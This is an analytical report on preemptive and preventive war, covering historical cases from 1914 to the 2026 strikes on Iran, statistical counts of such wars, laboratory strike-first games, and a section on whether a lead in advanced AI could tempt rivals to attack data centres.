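Both countries prefer peace to any war, so this is a stag hunt. But the declining country gives up only 1 unit of payoff by attacking a peaceful neighbour, and it attacks if it thinks the rising country is more than 20% likely to attack. The rising country would give up 21 units, and it attacks only if it puts that likelihood above 84% for the declining country. If power were equal and stable, the threshold would be 73% for both.

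A closing window therefore makes one side much more inclined to strike first and the other slightly more patient. The patient side is unlikely to attack, but it may well call up reservists or move its weapons in case it is attacked, and a neighbour whose breaking point is 20% can see these preparations as grounds for war.

If the window is large enough, the declining country attacks regardless of what it expects its rival to do. The rising country can foresee this and may strike first, even though it wanted peace. Levy noted that when one state preempts, historians can't tell from the sequence of events alone whether its opponent had wanted a preventive war all along but preferred not to start it.

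### Germany and the Russian army of 1917

In the early summer of 1914 Russia adopted the Great Programme, a plan to enlarge its peacetime army by about two fifths by 1917. French loans were paying for railways that would bring that army to the German frontier faster. Jagow, the German foreign secretary, later recalled Moltke telling him that spring that Russia would finish arming in two or three years, and that Germany should fight while it could still win. Moltke had held this view since at least 1912, when, as Levy quotes him, he said, "I believe a war to be unavoidable and: the sooner the better."

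As Van Evera argued, belief in the offensive made this prospect more alarming. The extra Russian soldiers might cut Germany's chance of winning from 70% to 30%, as in the first example, if attackers usually win, but only from 55% to 45% if defenders usually win. The smaller drop is worth 10, well short of the 30 that the two sides together would lose by fighting.

The window seems to have frightened the Russians too, if Yanushkevich's later account of their mobilisation is honest. This is the clearest link in 1914 between a preventive motive on one side and fear of attack on the other. But the Russians only mobilised, as one would expect from a side that benefited from delay.

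### Japan in 1941

Japan's window was closing faster. In the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile cut off Japan's oil supply. Japan's reserves would last two years at most. Late that year, Japanese naval planners estimated their fleet's strength at about 70% of the American fleet's and expected American shipbuilding to reduce the figure to about 30% by 1944.

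Few Japanese leaders thought they could defeat the United States outright. They hoped for quick conquests and then a negotiated peace, so the case does not fit well with Levy's condition that a state must think it can probably win without too much damage to itself. It fits better with his point that states tend to give more weight to losses than to equal gains. For Japan, giving in meant abandoning much of what it had conquered in China.

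On 27 November 1941, ten days before Pearl Harbor, American leaders warned their Pacific commanders to expect a Japanese attack, though they thought it would come in the Philippines or Southeast Asia rather than Hawaii. They did not consider striking first. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that the president and his advisers had discussed how to let Japan fire the first shot without too much danger to the United States.

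Levy's general explanation is that a stronger state can often absorb the first blow, as Israel did in 1973, while a weaker one rarely can. The United States, unlike Japan, also gained by waiting. So even though Washington was nearly certain of an attack somewhere, no race to strike first followed. But its precautions did shorten Japan's window of opportunity. The heavy bombers it was sending to the Philippines as a deterrent gave Japan one more reason to act before they arrived.

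### Windows that states let pass

From 1945 until August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, and it knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own. Some American officers favoured a preventive war, as did some civilians, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, though he wrote mostly of threatening war to make Moscow accept international control of the bomb. The Truman administration rejected the idea because it had few bombs at first, the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response, and many officials found an unprovoked attack repugnant. In the early 1960s, American officials also considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not act.

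The Soviet Union had a similar choice in 1969. Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river that March. China had already tested nuclear weapons but could deliver very few. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. The Americans disapproved, and in September the Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport and agreed to hold talks.

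China's leaders suspected that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. Their fear was a direct result of the window of opportunity. In October they left Beijing for the provinces, and the armed forces went on full alert. The alert could have convinced Moscow that China was about to attack, but neither side attacked.

Lebow's *Windows of Opportunity* (1984) challenged the theory by asking whether states attack when they have a window of opportunity, and often they don't. Moltke's uncle, who led the Prussian and then the German general staff, urged preventive action against France in 1867 and against Russia in 1887, but his government refused both times. Germany also did not attack Russia in 1905, when Russia had lost a war with Japan and was in the middle of a revolution.

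Levy objected that Lebow looked mainly at moments when one side happened to be strong, and less at moments when leaders feared decline. The objection is somewhat persuasive for 1905, because few Germans then foresaw how quickly Russia would recover. It is less persuasive for 1949 and 1969, when everyone could see that the rival's arsenal would grow. Van Evera could still be right that windows make war more likely, since a cause can raise a risk from very low to low. But these cases rule out the stronger claim that a state in relative decline will normally fight.

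Fatalism and the cost of war separate the wars from the near misses. Levy thought the motive was strongest in leaders who believed war was coming anyway, as Moltke did in 1912 and Frederick the Great did before the Seven Years' War. If nuclear retaliation raises each side's cost in the example from 15 to 60, the combined cost of 120 exceeds the whole prize, so even a shift from certain victory to certain defeat would not justify fighting. Levy cites the political scientist Richard Betts, who judged that the chance of preventive war had been "close to zero" for most of the nuclear age, while the chance of preemption had been considerably higher.

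### When everyone thinks it is the right year to fight

Power is relative, so if waiting until 1917 would hurt Germany, it ought to help Russia. Yet Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, found that all of continental Europe's great powers saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war. He took this as a sign that rationalist bargaining theory, which the examples above rely on, has limits. According to H-Diplo/ISSF, Marc Trachtenberg accepted that Germany fought a preventive war but found many parallels in Russian and French thinking, and argued that if its rivals reasoned the same way, Germany's preventive motive could not make it the main culprit.

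According to a summary by SIWPS, his institute at Columbia University, Snyder argues that worries about allies and conditions at home shaped each power's calculation. France shows how this could work. A war that began in the Balkans would bring Russia in from the start, whereas the Russians might hold back in a quarrel over Alsace. France had also lengthened military service to three years in 1913, and its voters might soon reverse this. A French leader could think 1914 a good year for war without believing that Russia would be weaker in 1917. Good Authority, a political science site for the public, adds that belief in the offensive made preventive war look like a way out.

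I find the puzzle less clear for Russia than for the others, because its leaders had an obvious reason to wait until their own programme was complete. "Favourable" may mean only that they thought they could fight in 1914 if they had to.

Two states can each see a window of opportunity at the same time. Levy disagreed with Van Evera and Snyder, who had both described prevention as a motive that only one side can have. Two states can both think they are declining if one misjudges the trend or if they measure power differently. Before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, France feared the rise of Prussia while Prussia worried about French army reforms. In 1941 Japan may have feared for its dominance in East Asia while the United States feared for its position in the world.

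When only one side has a window of opportunity, a slight fear of surprise attack may lead that side to strike first, while the other is more patient. If both sides have a window, either may strike first out of slight fear, and each can find evidence in the other's behaviour that it should not wait.

### Would a lead in AI open a window?

Some writers expect advanced AI to shift power far more than Russia's army programme threatened to. They think that once AI systems can do most AI research, a small lead may grow quickly until the leader has a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to dominate even nuclear-armed rivals. A rival who believes this will expect its window for attack to close once the leader gains that advantage.

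In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) used this idea to argue against an American race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks). If superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, and if states are rational and value their survival, China or Russia would have good reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the United States finished building it. Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. The rivals might not understand what is at stake, but this contradicts the assumptions of those who favour racing. The American project might stay secret, but this is unlikely given its size. Or the rivals might think they could win the race themselves, in which case an American victory is far from assured.

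They call such an attack preemptive, but in this report's terms it is preventive. They also argue that it could be limited, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope that the United States would not respond with nuclear war. Their argument depends on this hope, because nuclear retaliation for a strike on data centres would do the attacker more harm than almost any shift in power. Without such retaliation, the harm may be small enough to make prevention worthwhile. Levy noted that limited preventive attacks are less risky and may not require leaders to think war inevitable. One of his examples was the Israeli bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, but Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

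Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, saw the same danger and proposed using it as a deterrent, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence must expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with spies and hackers and then, if those fail, perhaps with missiles. Data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, and building them underground could take three to five times as long. Hendrycks and colleagues think this vulnerability already restrains the great powers. To keep it from causing a war, they recommend that states agree on the steps of escalation in advance, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

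Deterring attacks on AI data centres is only partly like nuclear deterrence. Bombing a rival's data centre does not destroy its missiles or its hackers, so the victim can hit back. But a state that is far behind in AI loses little if its own data centres are destroyed in return. It will also lose the ability to sabotage the leader once the leader's AI is good enough to stop it. The pressure to strike should therefore be greatest shortly before that point, and neither side can be sure when it will come.

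*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, objects that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. If this is right, the threat of attack is a poor deterrent, but the country in the lead also has less reason to fear a disarming strike.

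Others doubt that anyone could gain the advantage at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the dangers of a race but question whether the winner could dominate the losers. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects opposing views on whether artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in all areas, would upset the nuclear balance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent. Other writers think spies would soon erase any lead.

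Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that anyone would start a preventive war over AI. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power to stop something that looks harmless. They cite Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which studies the conditions that make such attacks more or less likely. Disbelief may be widespread in Beijing. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to watch American projects closely and competently, but notes that influential people there are more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence.

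But whether a state attacks depends on what its leaders believe, as it did in 1914. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. A government that saw its rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves might take risks like those the United States took over the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

The fear described so far is one-sided. The state in the lead gains by waiting, so it should be as patient as the rising country in the table. It is more likely to hide its progress and protect its data centres than to attack, although either precaution could persuade the other side that time is running out. The situation is more dangerous when both states think they are falling behind. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI capability, unlike aircraft or missiles, is hard to count, and that rivals will probably disagree about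 who is stronger. Each could then suspect the other of a hidden lead, which would give both a window at the same time.

Katzke and Futerman think the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. If so, verifying that nobody is building superintelligence would remove the window of opportunity. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, however, supporters of racing prefer racing alone to mutual restraint. That preference would make the race a prisoner's dilemma, and verification would need to be backed by penalties.

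A state that is going to get ahead anyway could try to convince the others that it won't use its power to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this and identifies two obstacles. Breaking a promise may no longer have serious consequences for a country once it has overwhelming power, and the people who made the promise may change their minds or lose office. A public pledge is particularly weak, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary. Measures that make domination technically difficult would be more convincing, but some of them depend on technology that does not exist.

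Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals who are unsure. To fear for its survival, a rival has to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it ruthlessly. If the rival gives each of these an even chance, given the ones before it, it sees a one in eight chance of facing all three. Measures that reduce the chance of ruthless use to one in five bring the overall chance down to one in twenty, which may be too low to justify a war. The reassurance also only needs to last until the rival catches up.

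In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose an approach that relies less on trust. They want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whoever leads the AI race, partly by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. A state that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough loses less by letting the window for attack close. But resilience could weaken the deterrent that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, since they want states to agree not to fortify their largest data centres. A government that heard its rival was moving computers underground would have to decide whether the rival feared an attack or was preparing to finish the race.

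## How many wars began as preemptive strikes

In the best-known count, only three of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 (4.5%) were preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. The political scientist Dan Reiter published this count in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995).

Reiter called a war preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. The main motive had to be fear rather than greed, and he excluded preventive wars. Most attackers have several motives, so whether fear was the main one is open to argument in all three of his cases. Historians dispute, for example, whether fear of attack drove the decisions of 1914.

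In October 1950 American-led forces pursued the defeated North Korean army towards the Yalu River, the border with China. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would fight if American troops went north, but American officials didn't believe him. Chinese soldiers began secretly crossing the river on 19 October, and their main offensive in late November drove the Americans back.

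China's leaders feared the United States, but much of their fear concerned the longer term. Mao Zedong cabled Zhou on 13 October that an enemy on the Yalu would pin down Chinese troops in the north-east, a concern closer to a preventive motive than a preemptive one. The historian Chen Jian has argued that Mao also had revolutionary ambitions at home and abroad. China's entry was preemptive only if its leaders expected China itself to be invaded soon, and it is hard to say how firmly they believed this.

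### The Six-Day War

The crisis of 1967 began in mid-May, when the Soviet Union falsely told Egypt that Israel was massing troops against Syria. President Nasser moved his army into the Sinai peninsula, expelled the United Nations force there, and closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea, to Israeli ships. Fear can't explain all of this, because Nasser kept escalating after his own chief of staff had visited Syria and found no sign of an Israeli build-up.

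On 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft began the Six-Day War by destroying most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study, calls it arguably the only unambiguously preemptive war of the preceding century. A Carnegie Council essay on the ethics of striking first describes it as the only actual case of preemption that seems clearly right.

Both sides' aircraft were vulnerable on their runways, and Israel had little room to retreat. Outside the Negev desert, no Israeli settlement was more than 20 miles from an Arab frontier, according to a student essay, *Pre-Emption and Israeli Decision-Making in 1967 and 1973* (Sudetic, 2014). Israel also relied on reservists, whom it needed time to call up and could not keep in uniform for long without damaging its economy. Schelling foresaw this problem with alerts that cannot be sustained.

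One dispute about the 1967 war is whether Egypt was about to attack Israel. The historian Michael Oren describes an Egyptian plan for an offensive in late May, which Nasser called off. Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's chief of staff during the war, said afterwards that the force Nasser first sent into Sinai was too small for an offensive.

The other question is whether Israel's leaders were afraid. The historian Roland Popp argues that they saw the blockade as an opportunity to use their military superiority with an appearance of legitimacy. Sudetic replies that Israel's quick victory is weak evidence of how the danger looked beforehand, when a recession and social divisions had made Israelis pessimistic.

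Popp's argument doesn't settle the matter, because a state that expects to win either way may still preempt to reduce its losses. But even in this case, the clearest on record, fear of attack was not Israel's only motive. Israel had said publicly that it would treat a closure of the straits as a cause for war, so the closure gave it a reason to fight whether or not an attack was imminent.

### Why another count is six times higher

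Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, estimated that 29% of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 were preemptive or preventive. His figure differs from Reiter's partly because it includes preventive wars, which Reiter left out, and partly because they used different methods.

Reiter judged what the attackers were thinking, while Lindley inferred it from existing databases, which record who attacked first and which states were "revisionist", meaning that they wanted to overturn the existing order. He reasoned that if a state content with the existing order attacked a revisionist one, it must have felt threatened. There were 15 such wars, or 19%. Adding the nine wars in which both sides were revisionist and the two in which neither was gives 26, or 33%.

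He used the attackers' strength to decide how many of the 11 doubtful wars to include. In the 15 clear cases, the attacker had on average 45% of the two sides' combined power, while revisionists who attacked contented states averaged 70%. The attackers in the doubtful wars averaged about 52%, as they would if eight of them resembled the first group and three the second. Adding those eight to the 15 clear cases gives 23 wars, or 29% of the 79.

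This last step is doubtful because weakness is not a reliable sign of a preventive motive. A state that fights because its window of opportunity is closing should attack while it is still strong. The 29% figure is best read as a guess within the range from 19% to 33%, and that range depends on whether the databases describe each state's aims correctly.

Classifying wars from databases sometimes produces strange results. One database names Poland as the state that took the first military action in the Second World War, which would make that war a preemptive or preventive one that Poland started. The American war in Vietnam also qualifies, because the databases class North Vietnam as the revisionist and the United States as the attacker. Lindley acknowledged these anomalies but kept them because he didn't want to choose cases to suit himself and expected the errors to run in both directions.

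The two counts hardly overlap, as his treatment of Reiter's three wars shows.

| War | Preemptive or preventive in Lindley's count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | No | Austria-Hungary appears as a revisionist attacking a contented state |
| Korean War | Possibly | It starts with North Korea's invasion, and both Koreas appear as revisionists |
| Six-Day War | Yes or no | One database has Israel starting it, the other Syria |

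A list of wars omits China's decision of October 1950 to enter the Korean War, because that war had already begun. It omits other attacks for the same reason. *Striking First* describes Germany's invasion of Norway in 1940, when Britain was preparing to mine Norwegian waters, as partly preemptive, but a list of wars has no separate entry for it or for Pearl Harbor.

Lindley also found that the share of clear cases doubled, from 15% before 1901 (five of 32 wars) to 30% after 1945 (seven of 23). Israel started three of those seven and India two, both against Pakistan, so the rise may reflect two bitter rivalries more than any change in how states generally behave.

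### Did stronger offence bring more wars?

Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* examines whether war in Europe was more common in periods when attackers had the advantage, rather than classifying individual wars. He judged the advantage from wars between roughly equal opponents, treating long wars of attrition as evidence that defence was stronger and short wars with decisive battles as evidence that offence was.

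By this measure, defenders had the advantage from 1648 to 1789 and attackers had it from 1815 to 1914. Yet the earlier period had more wars, and they were bloodier on average.

Fearon's explanation is that a strong offence makes war riskier for the people who start it. Suppose a ruler has a 60% chance of winning. If defence is strong, he will gain or lose a border province worth 10, so war is worth 6 − 4 = 2 to him before its costs. If offence is strong, he will either conquer his neighbour, a gain of 50, or lose his throne, a loss of 100. War is then worth 30 − 40 = −10 to him, so even a greedy ruler may prefer peace.

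This explains why rulers might start fewer wars of ambition, but not why they weren't more afraid of each other. A ruler who could lose his throne to a surprise attack has more reason to strike first if he sees one coming, yet Reiter found no preemptive wars in the nineteenth century either. Fearon suggested that states may see the danger in a new way of fighting and take diplomatic steps to contain it, as the great powers perhaps did after Napoleon.

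Van Evera studied the same century and found that war did follow offensive advantage. He counted diplomacy as part of the offence-defence balance, so Britain's readiness to help victims of aggression made defence stronger. Fearon objected that this comes close to saying that states have fewer wars when they act to avoid them. His objection seems fair, though he himself compares two long periods that differed in many other ways.

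Fearon also distinguished between a weapon that makes its owner more likely to win and one that makes it better to attack than to be attacked. People often confuse the two. If Germany's use of tanks in 1940 would have served it just as well against a French invasion, then tanks changed the balance of power but gave neither side a reason to attack first.

### Why frightened states usually wait

Reiter argued that preemption is rare mainly for political reasons. A state that fires first may lose allies, foreign sympathy and support at home, and these losses can outweigh the military gain. For this reason, German leaders in July 1914 wanted Russia to mobilise first.

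In Schelling's original payoff table, a side attacks once it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. Adding a political penalty of 0.3 for attacking raises the break-even point to 80%, and a government can rarely be that sure the other side will attack.

Israel decided against a preemptive strike in 1973. On the morning of 6 October, Prime Minister Golda Meir knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, and her chief of staff proposed an air strike. According to Sudetic, Meir first asked whether Israel would survive without one. Israel could withstand the first attack because of the territory it had captured in 1967, so she gave priority to world opinion and American support, and refused. Israel had struck first in 1967, when it had no such buffer. The comparison supports Schelling's argument for second-strike forces, although the buffer was also land that Egypt and Syria were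 fighting to recover.

Moral objections may matter too. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a 2008 report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, ranks them as probably the most important reason the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly. The same reluctance could restrain a government considering preemption.

Political damage matters less to a government that expects to be destroyed. *Striking First* warns that a weak state that thinks an American invasion is inevitable may attack first, because retaliation could hardly make its position worse.

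### What a count of wars leaves out

Reiter's figure is the share of wars that were preemptive, but a government in a crisis needs to know how likely preemption is when both sides are afraid and a surprise attack would give an advantage. The databases list about 2,300 military disputes between states since 1816. Three preemptive wars would mean a risk of 0.6% per dispute if 500 of those disputes had met these conditions, and 30% if only ten had. Nobody has a reliable count of such disputes, so the rarity of preemptive war is compatible with either figure.

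The number of dangerous disputes also depends on how much governments fear preemption. Leaders who know that moving missiles or calling up reservists could provoke an attack may avoid doing so, or may settle the dispute early. This caution creates a *selection effect*, because the wars it prevents would have shown how strong the fear was, but we can count only the wars that happened.

Fearon's bargaining model implies that first-strike advantages may also contribute to wars that no one would classify as preemptive. A historian who asks only whether the attacker feared an imminent attack will miss this effect.

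For nuclear weapons, the record is too short to be very reassuring. Suppose there have been twelve crises in which nuclear-armed rivals came close enough to war for preemption to be tempting. None led to a nuclear first strike, but if the risk had been 22% in each crisis, there would still have been about a 5% chance of getting through all twelve without one. This record rules out a very high risk per crisis, but the risk could still be large enough to be alarming over a century.

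### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Governments use the word "preemptive" more freely than Reiter did. When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders on 13 June 2025, its defence minister, Israel Katz, announced a preemptive strike. But Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu gave a preventive reason in his address that day, saying that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and could produce a weapon within a year, perhaps months. The American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

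A deadline for stopping a weapons programme is different from an imminent attack, though both create urgency. *Striking First* describes Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor as a similar borderline case, because Israel thought it had to act at once against a long-term threat. The United States joined the 2025 war on 22 June by bombing three nuclear sites. President Trump said the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, which is also a preventive aim.

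On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran together, on a much larger scale. Katz again called the attack preemptive, and Trump spoke of eliminating imminent threats. But much of what Trump listed was past Iranian violence or weapons Iran might have later.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a reason closer to the definition. He told reporters on 2 March that the United States had known Israel was going to act and that Iran would respond by attacking American forces. He said waiting for that attack would have meant more casualties. On this account, the United States expected to be attacked very soon and gained by going first. But the attack it expected was a response to one by its own ally, so restraining Israel might also have removed the danger. Trump said the next day that Israel had not forced him to act, and that in his opinion Iran was going to attack first. If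 he believed this and acted mainly because of it, the American attack was preemptive, but his other stated aims make that hard to establish.

Iran had at least as much reason to fear a surprise attack. It had suffered one eight months earlier, and it could see American forces gathering in the region. It threatened to retaliate if attacked, but it kept negotiating and did not strike first. Attacking American bases would have guaranteed a war that it may still have hoped to avoid.

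## Laboratory games in which people can strike first

Historians struggle to tell whether a government attacked out of fear, because they can't take away the other side's weapons and see whether the government would still have attacked. In a laboratory game, where two students play for small amounts of money, experimenters can remove one player's ability to attack and see whether the other still does.

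### A button that disarms the other player

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) gave two strangers 1,500 yen each and showed each a button on a computer screen. If neither pressed their button within a minute, both kept their money. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, and the other player lost 1,000 yen and could no longer press.

A successful attack leaves the attacker with 1,400 yen, 100 yen less than if neither player had attacked. A player who cares only about money should therefore press the button only if he thinks the other player might. But the attack also puts him 900 yen ahead of his victim, and a spiteful player might accept the loss for that lead. To separate fear from spite, the experimenters ran a version in which only one player had a working button, so that player had nothing to fear. Sixteen of 32 players pressed when both could, compared with only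 one of 26 when the other player could not attack.

With so few players, the true share of spiteful people could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about one in five, which is still far below half. However, the comparison may not isolate fear perfectly, because some spiteful players may press only when the stranger is armed and the attack can pass for self-defence.

Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, repeated the two-button game with 176 students at Hokkaido University in Japan, and 34 of them (19%) attacked. Afterwards the students rated how satisfied they would be with peace and with a successful attack. Of the 34 attackers, 17 preferred peace, 12 rated the two equally and five preferred the attack. The attackers recalled worrying more that their partner would attack first (5.5 on a seven-point scale, against 3.7 for the others).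 These answers support fear as the main motive, but the 12 indifferent attackers are hard to classify. Attackers may also say they were afraid in order to justify what they did.

The one-button version also shows how safe disarmed players were. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi connected this to the Japanese debate over Article 9 of the constitution, which restricts the use of military force. Supporters think the article promotes peace, while opponents think it tempts enemies to intimidate Japan. The results favour the supporters partly because an attacker in the game gains only a lead over the victim, whereas a real aggressor may want territory.

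### When attacking was the better choice

Suppose each player has an even chance of being first when both press. If the other player presses with probability *q*, waiting in the 2013 game earns 1,500 − 1,000*q* yen on average, and pressing earns 1,400 − 450*q*. Pressing therefore earns more on average once *q* exceeds about 18%.

The same calculation gives break-even points for later versions of the game with different payoffs, including one in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016). The count of 21 in the last row is the one that fits that paper's test statistics.

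| Experiment, one person against another | Yen after peace / striking first / being struck | Break-even chance | Players who pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, first study | 1,500 / 1,400 / 500 | 18% | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Simunovic and colleagues, second study | 1,500 / 1,400 / 500 | 18% | 40 of 132 (30%) |
| Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi | 1,000 / 900 / 500 | 33% | 34 of 176 (19%) |
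| Mifune and colleagues | 500 / 400 / 100 | 40% | 21 of 50 (42%) |

In the first study, attacking a randomly chosen opponent was worth 1,175 yen on average, compared with 1,000 for waiting. Players were right to fear an attack, because so many others attacked out of fear. In the third row, the attackers were too suspicious, and attacking cost them about 42 yen on average. In the last row, attacking and waiting were worth nearly the same.

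Schelling's first model, by contrast, predicts that if about 4% of players are spiteful and everyone knows it, everyone else should wait, because the danger is far below the 18% break-even point. But nobody told the players how rare spite was. They may have overestimated it, or they may have feared that the other player was afraid of *them*. Only the second is reciprocal fear in Schelling's sense, and the attack rates alone can't distinguish the two. An experiment could do so by giving a player a button and telling him that his partner doesn't know he has it. He would then know that his partner had no reason to fear him, so if he still attacked in self-defence, he must have expected spite.

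### Groups and rivals

Sorting people into arbitrary groups made no difference. In the second 2013 study, players attacked members of another group 32% of the time and members of their own 29% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 2017 the experimenters grouped students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. When paired with someone from their own group, 17 of 88 attacked, and 17 of 88 also attacked when paired with someone from the other group.

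Real nationality can matter more. When American, Chinese and Japanese students played one another, the Chinese and Japanese students attacked players from the other two countries more often than players from their own.

Governments decide in committees, so Mifune and colleagues also let some students play in groups of three. Each group had five minutes to discuss whether to press, and every member won or lost the same amount as a person playing alone. Groups facing other groups pressed 44% of the time, about as often as individuals facing individuals. But groups facing a single person pressed 72% of the time, while the single person pressed only 34% of the time. (These percentages again come from counts that fit the test statistics.)

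Both sides misjudged the danger. The groups faced opponents who pressed less often than the 40% break-even point, so they would have done slightly better by waiting, while the individuals badly underestimated the danger from the groups. Mifune and colleagues suggested that the groups may have expected a lone opponent to panic. If so, the groups attacked because they thought the other side was afraid of them, which is close to Schelling's burglar story. Another explanation Mifune and colleagues suggested was that a lone attacker could do three times as much total damage as he could suffer, although the damage per person was the same.

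Other experiments also suggest that threat is the trigger. Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2015), in *What Makes People Go to War?*, studied conflict between groups and found that the wish to protect one's own group motivated both retaliation and preemptive attacks. When they removed the threat from the other group, there was full peace. Halevy's experiments, which Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, examined hope and anger as well as fear. Raising the risk of attack led to more preemptive strikes, and in one experiment a loss of hope explained part of the increase. This makes sense in a stag hunt, where hoping that the other player will wait is a good reason to wait.

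### Arms races over many rounds

Nearly everyone who pressed the button in these games did so within the first second, leaving no time to build trust. Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, let two players earn money over many rounds. In any round, either could "deactivate" the other, who lost all earnings so far, earned much less from then on and could never strike back. The attacker gained no money. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and up to 80% of players struck. Mutual trust considerably reduced the hostility.

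In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) added weapons to this game and recruited 228 students at Monash University in Australia. In each of twelve rounds, a player earned A$1.70 to A$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for A$1. Striking cost A$1.50. If the player with more rockets struck, the other lost all previous lottery earnings and 90% of future ones. If the two had equal numbers, a strike by either ruined both. If the player with fewer rockets struck, only that player was ruined. The thirteenth and final round allowed strikes but no purchases.

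| Version | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spending on rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Both start with no rockets and can see each other's | 13 of 29 (45%) | A$7.22 |
| Both start with no rockets and can't see each other's | 3 of 29 (10%) | A$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, all visible | 21 of 30 (70%) | A$2.43 |
| The same half-rocket lead, plus trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | A$3.27 |

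In the first version, nobody struck while the two players had equal numbers of rockets. One player got ahead in 17 pairs, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, nine of them immediately. Abbink and colleagues took this as evidence for a balance of power. But Schelling distinguished numerical balance from the ability to retaliate, and this game combines them. A player who is attacked can ruin the attacker in return only if he has at least as many rockets. The result is therefore evidence for the value of second-strike forces at least as much as for the value of equal numbers.

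When equality was impossible, a large lead was safer than a small one. Of the 21 strikes in the third version, 15 came when the players were half a rocket apart. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A single purchase can reverse a half-rocket lead but not a larger one. The pattern resembles Chassang and Padró i Miquel's argument that very unequal strength can keep the peace.

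Most of these strikes were closer to prevention than to preemption, because a player who could see he was ahead was safe for that round and had to worry only about losing his lead. Striking could also save money, since it cost A$1.50 in the second round, whereas keeping up with a rival who bought a rocket every round would have cost up to A$11 more. A player who expected his rival to stop buying did not have this reason to strike. Three strikes in the first version came in the last round, when striking could no longer protect the leader or save him money, so spite or confusion probably explains them.

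Hiding the rockets reduced strikes even though players spent about as much on them. In 16 of these pairs, one player was ahead at some point without knowing it, and none of those pairs ended in a strike. All three strikes ruined both players, and one was a mistake. In the game, secrecy mainly made a would-be attacker worry that the other player had just as many rockets. Secrecy seems to have encouraged attack in July 1914, when governments feared that their opponents were secretly getting a head start.

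In the fourth version, players traded by bargaining over A$7 in each round. If their demands totaled A$7 or less, each received the amount he had demanded instead of his lottery winnings. They nearly always agreed, usually on an equal split, and the share of pairs with a strike fell from 70% to 27%. Trade gave players both more to lose from a strike and more experience of cooperating, so the comparison can't show which of these reduced strikes.

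### A game with a closing window

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, removed the fear of attack by letting only the declining player start a war. The game has two stages, each with a prize worth 1. In each stage, the rising player proposes how to divide the prize, and the declining player accepts or fights. War at either stage gives both prizes to the winner and costs each side *C*. The declining player's chance of winning is *P* in the first stage and lower in the second.

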